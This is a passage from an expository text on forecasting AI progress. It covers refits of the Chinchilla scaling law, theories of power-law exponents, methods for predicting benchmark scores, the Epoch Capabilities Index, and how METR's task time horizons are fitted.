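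L = 1.82 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2085.4/D^0.366

The two sets of constants give the following results for Chinchilla's compute budget.

| | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Predicted loss of Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Best number of parameters | 32 billion | 73 billion |
| Best number of tokens | 3.0 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 93 | 18 |

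The two versions of the formula differ by 2% in their predictions of Chinchilla's loss, and by more than a factor of two in how large they imply the model should have been. The refit agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods and with the model DeepMind built, so it supported the practical advice but replaced the formula people had been quoting. Besiroglu and colleagues also showed that the published error bars were far too narrow for the number of runs. Hoffmann's team later explained that their fitting program had stopped too early. Part of the gap in the table also comes from rounding the exponents for print.

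A formula can be nearly right about the loss and badly wrong about the best model size, because any smooth curve is almost flat near its lowest point. By the published constants, a model of 32 billion parameters would have had a loss only 0.007 below Chinchilla's. Fitting a formula by minimising errors in the loss therefore does very little to locate the minimum accurately. The flatness also limits the harm from choosing a slightly wrong size. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* compares real runs with a rule in which the penalty grows with the square of the logarithmic distance from the best size. Under that rule, the penalty for a model 10% too large is about a fiftieth of the penalty for one twice the best size. Kaplan's error was serious because it compounded with every increase in scale.

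### Explanations of the curve

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the power law, which the discussion so far has taken as given. Some of these explanations yield predictions that the curve alone does not.

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) distinguish two situations. In the one they call variance-limited, a developer keeps the model fixed and adds data, or keeps the data fixed and widens the model. The loss then approaches a limit, and the remaining gap is inversely proportional to the amount of data or the width. This follows from ordinary sampling error, since the variance of an average over D examples falls as 1/D. The exponent should therefore be 1 for any dataset and architecture, and they found this in experiments on standard networks.

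The exponents in Chinchilla's formula are well below 1 and belong to the other, resolution-limited situation. Images have a huge number of pixels, but realistic images vary in only d independent ways, where d is far smaller than the number of pixels. A trained network in effect divides this d-dimensional space into small regions and makes a separate prediction in each. Halving the width of the regions multiplies their number by 2^d, which requires 2^d times as much data or as many parameters. The exponent is then proportional to 1/d, and often about 4/d. With 40 dimensions it would be 0.1, and doubling the data would reduce the loss by 7%.

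With this theory, one can predict the exponent from the measured dimension of a dataset. In artificial tasks where Bahri and colleagues set the dimension, d, the exponents followed 4/d. On standard image datasets, they describe the relationship as "less clear". They also found that merging image categories into broader ones did not change the exponents, but adding noise to the images or switching datasets did. This is what one would expect if the exponent depends on the geometry of the inputs.

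Eric Michaud and colleagues, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), explain the curve by supposing that a model's knowledge and skills consist of many separate pieces, that some are useful far more often than others, and that the model learns the most useful ones first. If the k-th piece is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), a model that has learned the first n pieces has a remaining loss proportional to 1/n^α. Each piece takes up a similar number of parameters, so n is proportional to N and the exponent for parameters is α. A piece must also come up some minimum number of times in the training data before the model learns it, so n grows only as D^(1/(1+α)) and the exponent for data is α/(1+α).

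The skills theory links the exponents for parameters and data, which curve fitting treats as unrelated. Chinchilla's published parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the published 0.28. The refitted parameter exponent of 0.348 implies 0.26, but the refitted data exponent is 0.366. The same training runs therefore seem to support the theory or count against it depending on the fit. The theory also implies that the smooth loss curve is the sum of many abrupt improvements on particular skills. Mathematicians have since proved versions of it for some simple networks and tasks.

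The shape of the curve isn't enough to tell which of these accounts is right, because too many mechanisms produce a power law. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) mentions one study that found power laws in models trained on random walks, even though the data contained none, and another that derived them from the way networks pack many features into a limited number of dimensions. A better test is to calculate the exponent without fitting the loss curve, which the paper attempts for the case where the amount of training text is the limiting factor.

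Their argument starts from how far back in a text a model can usefully look. Words that are n tokens apart are correlated, and the correlation weakens as n^(−β). With P tokens of training text, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2). A model can therefore detect correlations only up to the distance at which the two are equal, which is n* = P^(1/(2β)). Looking further back makes the next token easier to predict, and the uncertainty that remains above the floor shrinks as n^(−γ). Putting n* in place of n gives

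L − floor ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written stories, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, they measured γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94, which gives an exponent of 0.141. Doubling the text should therefore cut the reducible loss by about 12% for the stories and 9% for the articles. The models they trained were consistent with both figures.

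This prediction is much less likely to be right by luck than a fitted curve, because the formula has no constant that can be adjusted to match the losses. Cagnetta and colleagues still had some choice, since the correlations in the Wikipedia text follow two different slopes, and they used the one that covers the distances in their experiments. They also had to estimate γ from a trained model, because counting word sequences directly is impossible at this scale, though different architectures gave consistent values. Their models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas current systems train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the argument applies to those systems.

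OpenAI's forecast does not use any of these explanations. The report cites earlier evidence that power laws fit well and then fits one. Cagnetta's formula could not have replaced the fitting, because it gives the exponent but neither the floor nor the multiplying constant. It is also less precise. The exponent for the Wikipedia text is uncertain by 0.025, which would leave the reducible loss uncertain by about a quarter over a 10,000-fold extrapolation. But someone who has the explanation can say how the exponent would change for text whose correlations fade more slowly, much as Galileo could say where shots at 40 and 50 degrees would land.

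### The case for a theory of deep learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that results like these are the beginnings of a science they call learning mechanics. Its subject would be the training process, and it would predict averages over the whole network, as the gas laws describe pressure without following each molecule. Like Nguyen, they think the obstacle is complexity, since nothing about training is hidden.

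Besides scaling laws, their evidence includes cases where theory now explains an earlier observation. One concerns sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around the model's current parameters. In simple forms of training, sharpness rises and then hovers near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. A short calculation shows where this number comes from. In a valley with curvature λ, each training step multiplies the distance from the bottom by (1 − ηλ). If λ is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the parameters overshoot by more each time. Further work showed how these growing swings push the network back towards flatter regions. Nobody has fully explained why sharpness rises to begin with.

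Theorists studying networks of infinite width worked out how the learning rate and other settings should change as a network gets wider. Developers can use this result to tune a small model and carry the settings over to a large one. This matters for loss forecasts, which depend on the large model being as well trained as the small ones. OpenAI has not disclosed how it made GPT-4's training predictable, so theory may have helped with that, even though fitting the curve did not require it.

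Simon and colleagues ask why loss follows a power law and what sets the exponent, and answer, "We still do not know." They count Cagnetta's work as progress, but no framework can yet predict exponents reliably across realistic settings. They regard such predictions as the decisive test of any explanation. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic essay by someone who works in the area, explains why. The exponent is a single number that depends on the data, the architecture and the training method all at once, so a theory that predicted it correctly would probably be right about all three.

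*Quick Paper Review*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the paper makes a better case that some theory will exist than that the theory will be broad or useful. According to the review, the field has so far mostly explained regularities that experimenters had already found, and has made few new predictions. The review adds that even the rules for carrying settings from small models to large ones could have come from experiment or from a simple toy model. A commenter on the post concludes instead from the same record that theorists have concentrated on the learning process when the important structure is in the data. Simon and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that the field needs a theory of both, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop.

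I'd put more weight on another of the review's objections, which would hold even if learning mechanics succeeded.

The theory would not identify the algorithms that a particular network has learned, and it could not be used to audit one. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behaviour and goals to psychology, and they expect researchers to need all three. A complete theory of the loss curve would explain why GPT-4's loss matched OpenAI's prediction, but not how GPT-4 answers a question about tax law.

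## Predicting benchmark scores from loss, compute and other benchmarks

A developer who forecasts that a model will reach a loss of 1.94 cannot tell from that number whether the model will write working programs or pass a chemistry exam. OpenAI forecast a coding score for GPT-4 as well as its loss, and the coding forecast was mostly right. Forecasts for other benchmarks have been less accurate, and researchers can now explain part of the reason for one common type of test.

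### OpenAI's forecast of coding scores

HumanEval is a benchmark of short programming problems, each of which asks for a Python function. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rates from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, using the formula

−(average log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is compute, α and k are positive constants, and the average covers a group of problems. The left side is zero for a model that always succeeds, and it grows as successes get rarer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model scores 2.0 on this scale, which means a typical pass rate of 14%, and that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the figure by 30%. A model with a thousand times the compute would then score 0.69, a typical pass rate of 50%.

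The method works only if small models succeed at least occasionally, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm and a very low one is hard to measure. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It recorded its forecasts before training ended, using only information it had before training began.

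OpenAI published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reports that the other forecasts did almost as well, except that GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest group. It gives no error figures. The omission of the set-aside problems is a more serious gap, since people often most want to know when a model will first do something its predecessors could not. This method can't predict that until the smaller models have begun to succeed.

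### Trends that reverse and abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The GPT-4 report also describes a task where extending the curve would have given the wrong prediction. The task, Hindsight Neglect, came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. Suppose a man takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $50 and a 10% chance of winning $200, and he wins. He should still have declined, because on average he would lose $25. But the model first sees several solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. A model that only checks whether the man won would match all the examples and then get this question wrong.

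OpenAI's earlier models did worse on the task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Researchers call a decline with size inverse scaling, and a decline followed by a rise U-shaped scaling. One explanation for the decline is that a tempting wrong answer can be more probable as text than the right one, so a larger model picks it more consistently. A forecaster who had only the falling scores had no reason to expect GPT-4's result. A forecaster who knew that the models were relying on who won could have guessed that a model able to work out the odds might stop doing so, but not how large it would have to be.

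Other scores stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply. In 2022 Jason Wei and co-workers called these emergent abilities, meaning abilities that larger models have but small ones lack, and that can't be predicted by extrapolating the small models' scores. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo answered in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if all ten are right. If five successively larger models have a 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% chance of getting each token right, their chances of getting the whole answer right are 0.1%, 0.6%, 2.8%, 11% and 35%. On a test of 100 questions, each of the first two models would more likely than not score zero. The ability would seem to appear suddenly, even though accuracy per token rose steadily.

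OpenAI's use of log pass rates and large numbers of attempts fits this argument. But changing the scoring does not remove every jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some sudden improvements remained "stubbornly emergent". Du et al. (2024) claimed that scores become predictable only once a model's loss falls below a threshold.

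Calling a jump an artefact of scoring does not help a forecaster much. If the task is to write a program that runs, a program with nine in ten tokens correct can still fail, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters in practice. A smooth per-token curve helps only if the forecaster can convert it into that score. The calculation above did so by assuming that errors on different tokens are independent, which they often are not.

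### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Many well-known benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. Scores on these should be among the easier ones to predict, since the model only has to pick from a short list. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced the steps between the loss and the final score in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024; final version at ICML 2025).

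To score a multiple-choice question, an evaluation program starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. This is the same sort of quantity as the loss, but for a single question. The program converts the logarithm into a probability, discards everything except the listed options, and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. It marks the model right if the correct option has the highest probability.

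| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the likeliest wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the other two wrong answers together | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Logarithm of the correct answer's probability | −3.9 | −2.3 | −1.2 |
| Correct answer's share of the four options | 40% | 33% | 50% |
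| Mark | right | wrong | right |

The probability of the correct answer rises at every step, and a forecaster could reasonably extend that trend. But the answer is marked right, then wrong, then right again, because the medium model gives one wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one. Knowing that the correct answer has a probability of 40% would not be enough to predict the mark. The model is right if the other three options split the remaining 60% evenly, but wrong if one of them has all of it.

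To measure how much each step matters, Schaeffer and colleagues tested five model families, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely a family's scores correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. That fell to about 40% when they restricted the probabilities to the listed options. Converting these probabilities into right-or-wrong marks weakened the correlation further. Correlations weakened in the same order across most combinations of benchmark, family and statistic.

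A smoother score doesn't solve the problem. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the share of probability the model gives each option and the ideal share (100% for the correct option and zero for the rest), so it has no sudden switch from wrong to right. But it still depends on the shares given to the wrong options, and it followed compute no better than the correct option's share did.

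Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not cancel out over hundreds of questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes a question's score only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer. This shows that accuracy cannot be calculated from the average probability of the correct answer alone, but average accuracy need not be irregular, and on some benchmarks it is quite smooth.

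They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer separately for every question. This might work, since the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as models grow. But for a given probability of the correct answer, the probabilities of the wrong ones vary by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers leave open whether anyone can forecast them accurately.

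This is a mechanistic explanation, so a test designer can use it to predict the effect of changing a question. For example, replacing a plausible wrong option with an obviously wrong one could make erratic scores on a question predictable. But it explains only the marking procedure, not why the medium model gave that wrong answer such a high probability.

### How often downstream scaling laws fit

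Lourie and colleagues went back to an earlier study by Gadre and co-workers and checked 46 tasks one at a time. In the best case, the score follows

score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

so it becomes a straight line once the loss has been transformed. They found smooth, predictable improvement of this kind on 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy, showed no trend, or jumped in a way that an S-curve fitted better. These were ordinary, widely used benchmarks.

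A model's loss also depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a question-answering task called CoQA. The RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to do so when it was measured on computer code.

They then compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, followed a clean scaling law in one study but went up and down in the other. The studies gave the models different numbers of answer options. We would expect such a difference from Schaeffer's mechanism, but the studies also used different model designs and prompts, so the number of options may not be the cause.

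The 39% figure is probably not a permanent limit. One study found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only because its models were too similar in loss, and the study with a wider range of losses did find one. Gadre's group also found clearer trends by averaging over many tasks. Lourie and colleagues themselves think better techniques may solve some of these problems, much as training neural networks went from notoriously difficult to routine.

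*Small-Scale Experiments* points to a more encouraging result from 2025. Mayilvahanan and co-workers found that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). This is compatible with the 39%. Loss could completely determine a score even if the curve relating them has a bend, and a forecaster with data from only one side of the bend would get the other side wrong.

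### Giving the forecaster more information

In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws, which use published results from existing models instead of results from a series trained for the purpose. They inferred a few hidden variables from each model's scores on several benchmarks. They then related compute to these variables, and the variables to the score they wanted to forecast. The method can forecast a new model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others, provided that the model's strengths follow the same pattern as those of earlier models.

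Scores on a hard benchmark are also difficult to predict, because if all the small models score close to zero there is no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested one way round this, which is to give the small models hints. A model could see the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words blanked out, or a stronger model that had the solution could influence its choice of each token. The hint level H measures the amount of help, and at H = 0 the model works alone.

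They found that accuracy rises smoothly with the hint level and that extra help acts much like extra compute. In its simplest form, their formula is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = β₁C + β₂H + β₃

where C is now the logarithm of compute to base 10 and the three β values are fitted constants. (The full version has three more constants, which allow for a floor and for upper and lower limits.) Take invented values of 2, 8 and −47. A model trained with 10^20 arithmetic operations would score 0.09% alone, which is too low to measure on most tests. With a hint level of 0.5 it would score 5%, and with 0.75 it would score 27%. A model with a thousand times the compute would also score 27%, with no hint at all. The researchers can therefore find β₁ and β₂ by testing small models with various amounts of help, then set H to zero and calculate the score of a large one.

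Van Adrichem and colleagues' best test used Delphi, a public series of models trained with one recipe at twelve levels of compute. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Delphi models trained with less than 10^22 operations score between 0.5% and 2% without hints. Using the scores that models trained with at most 10^20 operations got with hints, van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the 10^23 model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across Delphi and several families of finished chat models, using hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

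The ordinary curve did especially badly when it had very little data. Fitted to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on a mathematics competition, it predicted close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points. But the main comparisons exclude cases where every model already scored above zero, where an ordinary curve would have had a better chance of predicting well. The researchers also chose the formula after looking at results from whole model families, including the largest models, so these are tests on held-out data rather than advance predictions.

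The hinted forecasts also needed repeated training runs. When the researchers used one run at each level of Delphi's compute instead of several, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Hints require problems with verified, readable solutions, which van Adrichem and colleagues expect to become harder to find for tests that the best models have not yet mastered.

### Using one neural network to forecast another

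All these methods require someone to choose a functional form. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a neural network to forecast scores. Its inputs are a model's scores at several points during training, the amount of compute used between those points, and the probabilities the model currently gives to 256,000 individual tokens of text. Ordinary loss averages those probabilities into one number, so two models with the same loss may be good at predicting different things. The network predicts a range for the model's score later in training.

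Hu and colleagues trained the network on 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes up to a billion parameters and 24 collections of text. With 66 tasks, this gave 9,504 score histories. They then had the network predict the rest of each new run from the first 20%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for an S-curve that predicts scores from loss. The network also did better on models of up to 12 billion parameters and on one with a partly different architecture, where the S-curve's errors were about four times as large as on familiar runs. When they withheld 13 tasks from training, the network still predicted scores on those tasks more accurately than S-curves fitted directly to them.

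Each method had an advantage in the comparison. Hu and colleagues gave the S-curve the model's true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have. The network used early scores from the run it was forecasting, and the S-curve did not. A version of the network that used only past scores achieved about 90% of the improvement, and adding token probabilities produced the rest. Early scores alone were not enough to beat the S-curve, though. Another network that used them, but was trained on artificial learning curves, did only about as well as the S-curve. The method also can't be used until a fifth of the run is finished, whereas OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 used only much smaller models.

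The forecasts are useful within those limits. The network correctly picked the better of two training runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-curve. Its stated ranges were also about right, since those meant to contain 80% of results contained 77.6%.

But nobody knows how the network arrives at its forecasts. Hu and colleagues leave interpreting its 19.5 million parameters to future work, which they hope might suggest better formulas. The network's assumptions are hidden in those parameters, so a critic can't point to them as they could with an S-curve, which assumes, for example, that scores never fall as loss improves. The forecasting error fell by 44% without anyone learning more about why language models improve, and the network now needs explaining too.

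Schaeffer and colleagues, by contrast, explained why a whole class of forecasts goes wrong, but they have not yet used the explanation to make a more accurate forecast. Toulmin drew a similar contrast between the Babylonians, who predicted astronomical events without explaining them, and the Ionians, who offered explanations but could not predict. The explanation of multiple-choice scores, however, has much better evidence than the Ionian Anaximander's theory that the sun is a hollow wheel filled with fire.

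### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Most public forecasts of AI progress extend a trend over calendar time, since outsiders rarely know how much compute a developer has used. Individual benchmarks are poorly suited to this because early models all score near zero on a hard test, and within a few years, or even months, the best models all score near the maximum. The benchmark is then saturated, and its scores no longer show whether models are improving.

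Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here C_m is the model's capability (C no longer stands for compute), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fit these values to all the known scores at once. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change the predicted scores, so they fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

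They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and kept only models with results on at least four. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 would score 17% and GPT-5 93%. On a harder one with a difficulty of 3.0 and the same slope, they would score 0.4% and 20%. The first benchmark has little room to measure progress beyond GPT-5, and GPT-4 scores close to zero on the second, but models tested on both make it possible to place the two benchmarks on the same scale. Epoch publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic has made its own version.

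The method uses no dates or compute figures, so it doesn't force progress to look regular. Even so, the capability of the best models rose roughly in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year, which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Capability can rise in a straight line even when scores on individual benchmarks follow S-curves, because new, harder benchmarks replace old ones as they saturate.

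### The change of slope around April 2024

Ho and colleagues fitted a trend with one change in slope, and the best fit put that change in April 2024. The capability of the best models rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards. Extending the earlier line to August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, would have given a forecast about 0.45 units too low, which is most of a year's progress at the average rate.

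The evidence for a real acceleration is weaker than those two numbers suggest. Ho and colleagues had set the threshold for detecting an acceleration at a doubling of the slope, and the slope rose by a factor of 1.95. When they ran their procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They therefore recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further. They also note that a separate study of the length of tasks models can complete found a possible speed-up in 2024.

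A likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. But the estimated bend comes several months before these models appeared, so either the date is imprecise or something else contributed. Nobody could have predicted the change from the index alone, because it measures how capable models are and contains no information about how developers build them.

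The trend also combines the effects of several causes. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held fixed, better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year. On that estimate, the trend of 0.55 would fall by almost half if developers stopped increasing compute. But they could make the estimate from only three families of models, and it ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. As with Moore's and Wright's laws, the curve over time could predict well for years without showing what would happen if one of its causes changed.

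### What saturated and faulty benchmarks do to the trend

Combining benchmarks reduces the problem of saturation but does not remove it. At the flat ends of an S-curve, a large difference in capability makes only a small difference in score, so the estimate depends heavily on a few questions. Most models still do badly on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think this has made the fitted difficulty of those benchmarks too high.

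Errors in a benchmark's answer key also distort capability estimates more near the top of the scale. Suppose 10% of the official answers are wrong, and a model answers 98% of the questions correctly. It will score about 88%. On the invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 4, a score of 98% implies a capability of 2.97, and 88% implies 2.50. The errors therefore lower the estimate by 0.47 units, which is most of a year's progress. For a weaker model whose true score is 50%, the same errors would lower it by only about 0.05 units.

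Errors in a benchmark's answer key can therefore make progress appear to slow as models approach the top score. If the benchmark is then corrected, scores jump even though the models haven't changed. A forecaster who compares new models' scores on the corrected version with old models' scores on the faulty one will see an acceleration that never happened. It is safer to retest the old models or treat the corrected version as a separate benchmark. The index averages over many benchmarks, so one faulty benchmark would normally have a smaller effect on it, but several with similar faults could still distort the trend.

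The choice of benchmarks affects the index in other ways. If Epoch split one benchmark into two similar halves, the fit would give those questions twice the weight without adding any information. Ho and colleagues also think their collection probably contains too much mathematics and reasoning. A forecast of the index therefore depends partly on which tests researchers have chosen to write.

Even so, a combined measure can be much steadier than its parts. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They asked whether the benefit of a larger model is roughly the same across benchmarks, architectures and contributors. Their measure of reliability is

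β² / (β² + variance of the slope)

where β is the average gain from a tenfold increase in size. For raw benchmark scores it came to 0.53, which means that the slope varied almost as much as its average value. For a general ability that they inferred statistically from individual questions, it was 0.97. (Many of the entries are modified copies of a few original models, which they tried to allow for.)

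The general measure is steady, but it leaves out whatever is specific to one skill. Hardy and colleagues found that gains from scale on one benchmark can accompany losses on another. Someone who forecast Ho and colleagues' index perfectly would still have been wrong about some benchmark scores. Their own figures show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark than its overall capability implied, and that Claude models did worse than expected on one that involves interpreting images.

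## How METR's task time horizon is fitted, and what the fit leaves open

A score of 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale can be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores on that scale. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures AI progress in a more familiar unit, the working time of a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long a model can work on its own. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

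### From passes and failures to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a three-second task, the model picks out the shell script from four file names. A task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data files to another format, inferring the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, timed them, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, with software that let it run commands and see the output. The researchers converted every result to a pass or fail.

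For each model, they fitted the curve

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here σ is the same S-curve as in Ho and colleagues' formula, p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes humans time t, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. METR measures difficulty by human time, whereas Ho and colleagues infer it from the models' scores.

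Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). These horizons imply a β of almost exactly 1 (with natural logarithms), which simplifies the formula to p = h/(h + t). The curve therefore gives this model a 20% chance of succeeding at a four-hour task and 11% at an eight-hour one.

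The same curve supplies the horizon for any other success rate. For 80% it is

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR calculates the 80% horizon from h and β instead of measuring it separately. A model's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the model gets better at tasks far beyond its horizon, because the improvement makes the fitted curve flatter.

A model's success rate on an individual task can be far from 50%, even when the task's length matches the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

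### From horizons to a doubling time

In the second stage, METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms:

log h = a + b × release date

The doubling time is log 2 divided by b. The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, which is nearly twelve doublings. The line through all the leading models gave a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240).

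The first stage fits each model's S-curve without using its release date, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Nothing in the method therefore forces the horizons to rise steadily, and neither does putting human time on a logarithmic scale. If horizons had grown by a fixed number of minutes each year, the points would have bent away from a straight line on that scale. METR tried that pattern on the models released up to March 2025, and the straight line through the logarithms fitted much better.

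METR fits both stages without an account of how the models work. It uses only passes and failures, human completion times, and model release dates, and ignores a model's size, its training compute, and what it did during a task. The first stage would give anonymous freelancers the same horizons if they had the same passes and failures. Which tasks a model passed also matters fairly little. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that horizons calculated from overall success rates alone are usually within 25% of those from the full method.

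Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the line more than any single horizon. If the tasks are unusually hard for their length, every model's horizon comes out too short, but the slope hardly changes. The data also span about twelve doublings, so an error of one doubling at either end has little effect on the slope.

The slope is less certain over shorter periods. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised suite of 228 tasks, and retested some older models. Its time horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the one since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The change came mostly from the mix of tasks, and METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

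### How modelling choices move the horizon

METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the original suite, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty hours. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026) about common misreadings of the work, wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR computes its confidence intervals by resampling the tasks at random many times and refitting the curve each time, so they account for chance in the selection of tasks but not for error from using an unsuitable curve.

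Alexander Barry examined the curve in a later note for METR (2026) and explained a recent mistake in the fitting. Until March 2026, the fitting program penalized large values of β, which made every curve a little too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

He then tried other reasonable choices on Claude Opus 4.6, which at the time had the longest horizon.

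| Method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 12 hours |
| Treat every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Leave out the tasks that METR has made public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correct for noise in the human times (a rough estimate) | 7 hours 38 minutes |

The second row is the strangest, because better results give a shorter horizon. An S-curve that fits the medium and long tasks well predicts almost certain success on the very short ones. Models occasionally fail those, and the fitting method heavily penalises a failure to which the curve gives almost no probability. The program therefore flattens the whole curve to accommodate a few careless mistakes. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there is little data to hold down the far end of the flattened curve, and it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without the failures on short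 tasks, the curve can fall more steeply and cross 50% at a shorter length.

The third row mostly reflects five public research tasks. Opus 4.6 did far better on them than its predecessor, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry thinks the result shows how much a handful of tasks can matter.

The human completion times are another source of error. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The longest listed times are especially likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's time moves it toward the top of the range. To correct for this, Barry added extra noise to the times, measured how the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. He warns that the true correction could be anything from zero to 60%.

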